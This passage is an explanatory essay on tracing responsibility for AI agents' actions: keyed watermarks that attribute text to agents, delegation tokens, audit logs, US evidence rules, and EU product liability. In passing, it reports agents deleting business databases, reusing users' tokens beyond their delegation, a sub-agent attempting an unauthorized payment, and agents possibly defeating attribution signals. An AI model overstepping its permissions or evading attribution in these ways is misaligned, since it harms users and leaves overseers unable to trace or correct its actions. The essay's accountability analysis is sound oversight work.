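People often copy an AI system's text into an email or a report, which separates it from the logs. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to identify which agent wrote each part from the text alone. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes how likely its model is to choose particular words. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the finished text, scores how well each passage fits each key, and marks a boundary where the best match changes.

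The researchers tested the method on groups of four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. It assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. The order it inferred for the handoffs between agents also closely matched the true order, with a similarity of 0.912 to 0.949, where 1 is a perfect match.

Results were much weaker when the researchers removed every agent's name from transcripts of failed tasks and tried to identify the agent responsible. The method was right 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives. This is partly because blame is hard to assign even from a full transcript. When Zhang and colleagues introduced these transcripts in 2025, their best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time, though newer models may do better.

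An auditor could use the method to narrow a search, but an answer that is wrong three times out of four is a poor basis for blaming anyone. The operator must install the keys before the agents write anything, and the experiments assume the agents use their own keys honestly. Nian and colleagues list deliberate attempts to defeat the signal as an open problem. The method can't restore a missing approval or repair an altered log.

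### Recording permission and the decisions behind it

Many online services let an app act for a user through the OAuth 2.0 standard, which assumes that the user is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from the user to one app. Otsuka and colleagues explain that agents often work around these assumptions by reusing the user's token or a broad access key. The service then can't distinguish the agent from the user. An *on-behalf-of* token solves part of the problem by naming the user and the agent in separate fields.

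*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea with one token that identifies the user, another that identifies the agent, and a *delegation token* that connects them and states what the agent may do. A service can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and whether the agent may take the requested action.

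If an agent delegates to sub-agents, somebody has to check each delegation. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, requires services to validate the whole chain of delegation and forbids any agent from passing on more permission than it has. In Priya's case, the bank could receive proof that she had authorized the agent to pay up to €40,000 to account 17 and that the agent had passed this permission to the sub-agent, so the bank could refuse an order to pay account 52. The bank would also have its own copy of the authorization, which the firm couldn't edit.

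A delegation token could also help to show what each party knew. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a medical portal and misses a specialist's video assessment, leaving the doctor to rely on an incomplete diagnosis. If the token had included a notice that the agent couldn't process video, the portal could have requested a human review. After an injury, the token would also be evidence that the portal had received that warning. But a token records only the permission, so it can't show that the agent stayed within the user's intentions or used a permitted action sensibly.

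Some decisions that lead to harm happen long before an agent runs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording approvals, waivers and formal sign-offs in the same tamper-evident log as technical changes. It describes an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model the customer was using, what instructions and settings were in force, who approved the release, and whether anyone made an emergency change. In many companies this information is spread across emails, configuration files and several development tools.

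These records can change who looks responsible. Suppose Priya's manager had signed a waiver that allowed payments under €50,000 without a second check of the account number. A log of the payment would show Priya's approval, while the waiver would show that her manager had removed the check. Nian and colleagues point out that Ojewale's events cover the model from training to monitoring but not the tool calls and handovers of each run. An investigator would need both kinds of record, but the company under investigation usually writes the governance records itself.

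### Getting an agent's log into a US court

According to ComplexDiscovery, no court had ruled directly on how to authenticate an AI agent's log by the end of August 2026. Until one does, lawyers have to reason from the rules for other computer records.

US courts generally exclude *hearsay*, an out-of-court statement that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. The federal rule covers only statements by people, so in 2015 a federal appeals court accepted coordinates that Google Earth had generated automatically. An automatic entry for a tool call would probably fall outside the rule too, but a reason that Priya typed into an approval form would be a person's statement.

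The firm may be able to use Priya's statement under the exception for business records. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at about the time of the event. The firm must regularly make such records and keep them in the ordinary course of its work. The other side can still have the record excluded by showing that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy. In 1943 the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway worker's statement about a crash as a business record, because such statements were mainly useful for litigation and not for running a railway. By the same reasoning, a routine log has a better chance of being admitted than a report the firm writes after an incident.

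The firm's opponent has an easier task because a party's own statements generally don't count as hearsay when the other side uses them against it. This resembles Zhao's result that a company's records can contradict its claim more easily than support it.

Whoever offers a log must also *authenticate* it, which means producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they say it is. They can do this by describing the system that made the log and showing that it produces accurate results. Since December 2017, a qualified person's written certificate can replace a live witness for records that an electronic system generated, under Rule 902(13), and for copies of digital data, under Rule 902(14). Experts usually verify such copies by comparing hashes.

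A matching hash shows only that the log hasn't changed since somebody hashed it. If the payment happened on 1 May and the firm's lawyers copied and hashed the log on 3 June, an employee could have edited it in between. Nian and colleagues make the same point about signing a log afterwards. A hash also doesn't show that the entries are true, whenever it was made. The rules reflect this limit, since a certificate under Rule 902(13) doesn't prevent the other side from objecting that the information is unreliable (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

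If a business regularly records a certain kind of event, a party may also use the absence of an entry as evidence that the event didn't happen. In one of ComplexDiscovery's exercises, a student argues that this evidence should count only if the party first proves that the system was able and configured to record such an event. The student knows of no decision that requires this proof for agent logs, but the requirement is sensible, because SWE-agent's logs looked complete even though 37 tool calls were missing.

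### The stalled federal rule on AI evidence

Another difficulty arises when an AI system gives something like an expert opinion. A human expert has to show that their methods are reliable, but a person who typed in a question and printed the answer may know nothing about how the system works. In August 2025, the committee that Judge Furman chairs published a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability standards for experts to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert witness.

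After receiving mixed comments, the committee rewrote the proposal in May 2026. According to Furman, the new draft covers only AI, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The explanatory note suggests that judges consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

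The draft probably wouldn't cover a plain entry showing that an agent sent an email at 10:02, because a human witness wouldn't need expertise to say the same thing. It probably would cover an AI system's analysis of why a payment went wrong. Investigators who use a model to read thousands of transcripts, as METR did, should therefore expect questions about the model as well as the transcripts.

The committee didn't send the new draft out for comment, which it would have to do before adopting it. It planned an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching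 toward mothballing" the project.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes treating an AI system's statements as hearsay instead. He argues that no current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Under the hearsay rules, a court would exclude such a statement unless an exception applied. Furman's committee thinks hearsay is a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, which is impossible with an AI process. Bellin's approach would at least suit an agent's confession like the one in the PocketOS case, because it resembles a person's account more than a machine's measurement.

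### Who pays when a record is missing

If the evidence fits both sides' stories, the party with the burden of proof normally loses. That party is usually the injured person, who had no control over the logging. In the US, a party that loses electronic records can face penalties only if it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them and the data can't be restored or replaced. A court may tell the jury to assume that the lost data was unfavourable, but only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. A careless company therefore faces milder measures, as Tesla did in *Benavides*.

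The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives claimants more help. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets.

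If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely.

Suppose an agent deletes somebody's family photos and its vendor refuses to produce the log. The court would presume a defect, and the vendor would have to prove otherwise. If the vendor had never kept a log, there would be nothing to disclose, so this presumption might not apply. The Directive partly closes this gap by also presuming a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. Its introduction gives the example of a product that lacks logging functions required by law. But the AI Act's logging duties don't start until December 2027, and they will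 cover only high-risk systems. For most agents, a vendor that records little may still be in a better position than one that records a lot and refuses to share it.

The Directive protects only individuals. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. Priya's firm couldn't use it to recover the €40,000, and Lemkin and PocketOS couldn't use it to claim for their deleted business databases.

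### When the records point at the nearest person

An approval log usually contains a name and a time, so the approver is often the easiest person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A human operator can absorb the blame for a system they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. A camera in the car filmed the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looking down, and records from the streaming service Hulu showed that a television programme was playing on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

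Investigators learned much more about the company's part from the car's data. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Detailed records can therefore lead investigators to spread responsibility or concentrate it, depending on whether the records cover the company's decisions as closely as the worker's.

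More detail about the approver won't show what they understood. A firm could save the exact screen Priya saw and record how long it was open and how many requests she handled that day. If she approved 200 requests in an hour, she averaged 18 seconds on each, which would be good evidence that the review was superficial. If the screen was open for longer, she may have been checking the account number or been away from her desk. This data could also be used against her, so the firm should record who set her workload and whether she had a practical way to refuse a request.

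Some people would make the company liable whichever component or employee made the mistake, which would avoid much of this inquiry. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer sued after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and found the airline negligent without working out which part of the chatbot had failed. The customer didn't need an internal log because he had a screenshot of the advice.

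Strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, would simplify such cases further. It is fairer to an injured person who has no access to the company's systems, but it doesn't remove the need for records. Under the EU Directive, for example, a claimant still needs evidence of a defect unless a presumption applies. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them. The company that pays may then seek a contribution from the others, but it may have to prove which component failed.
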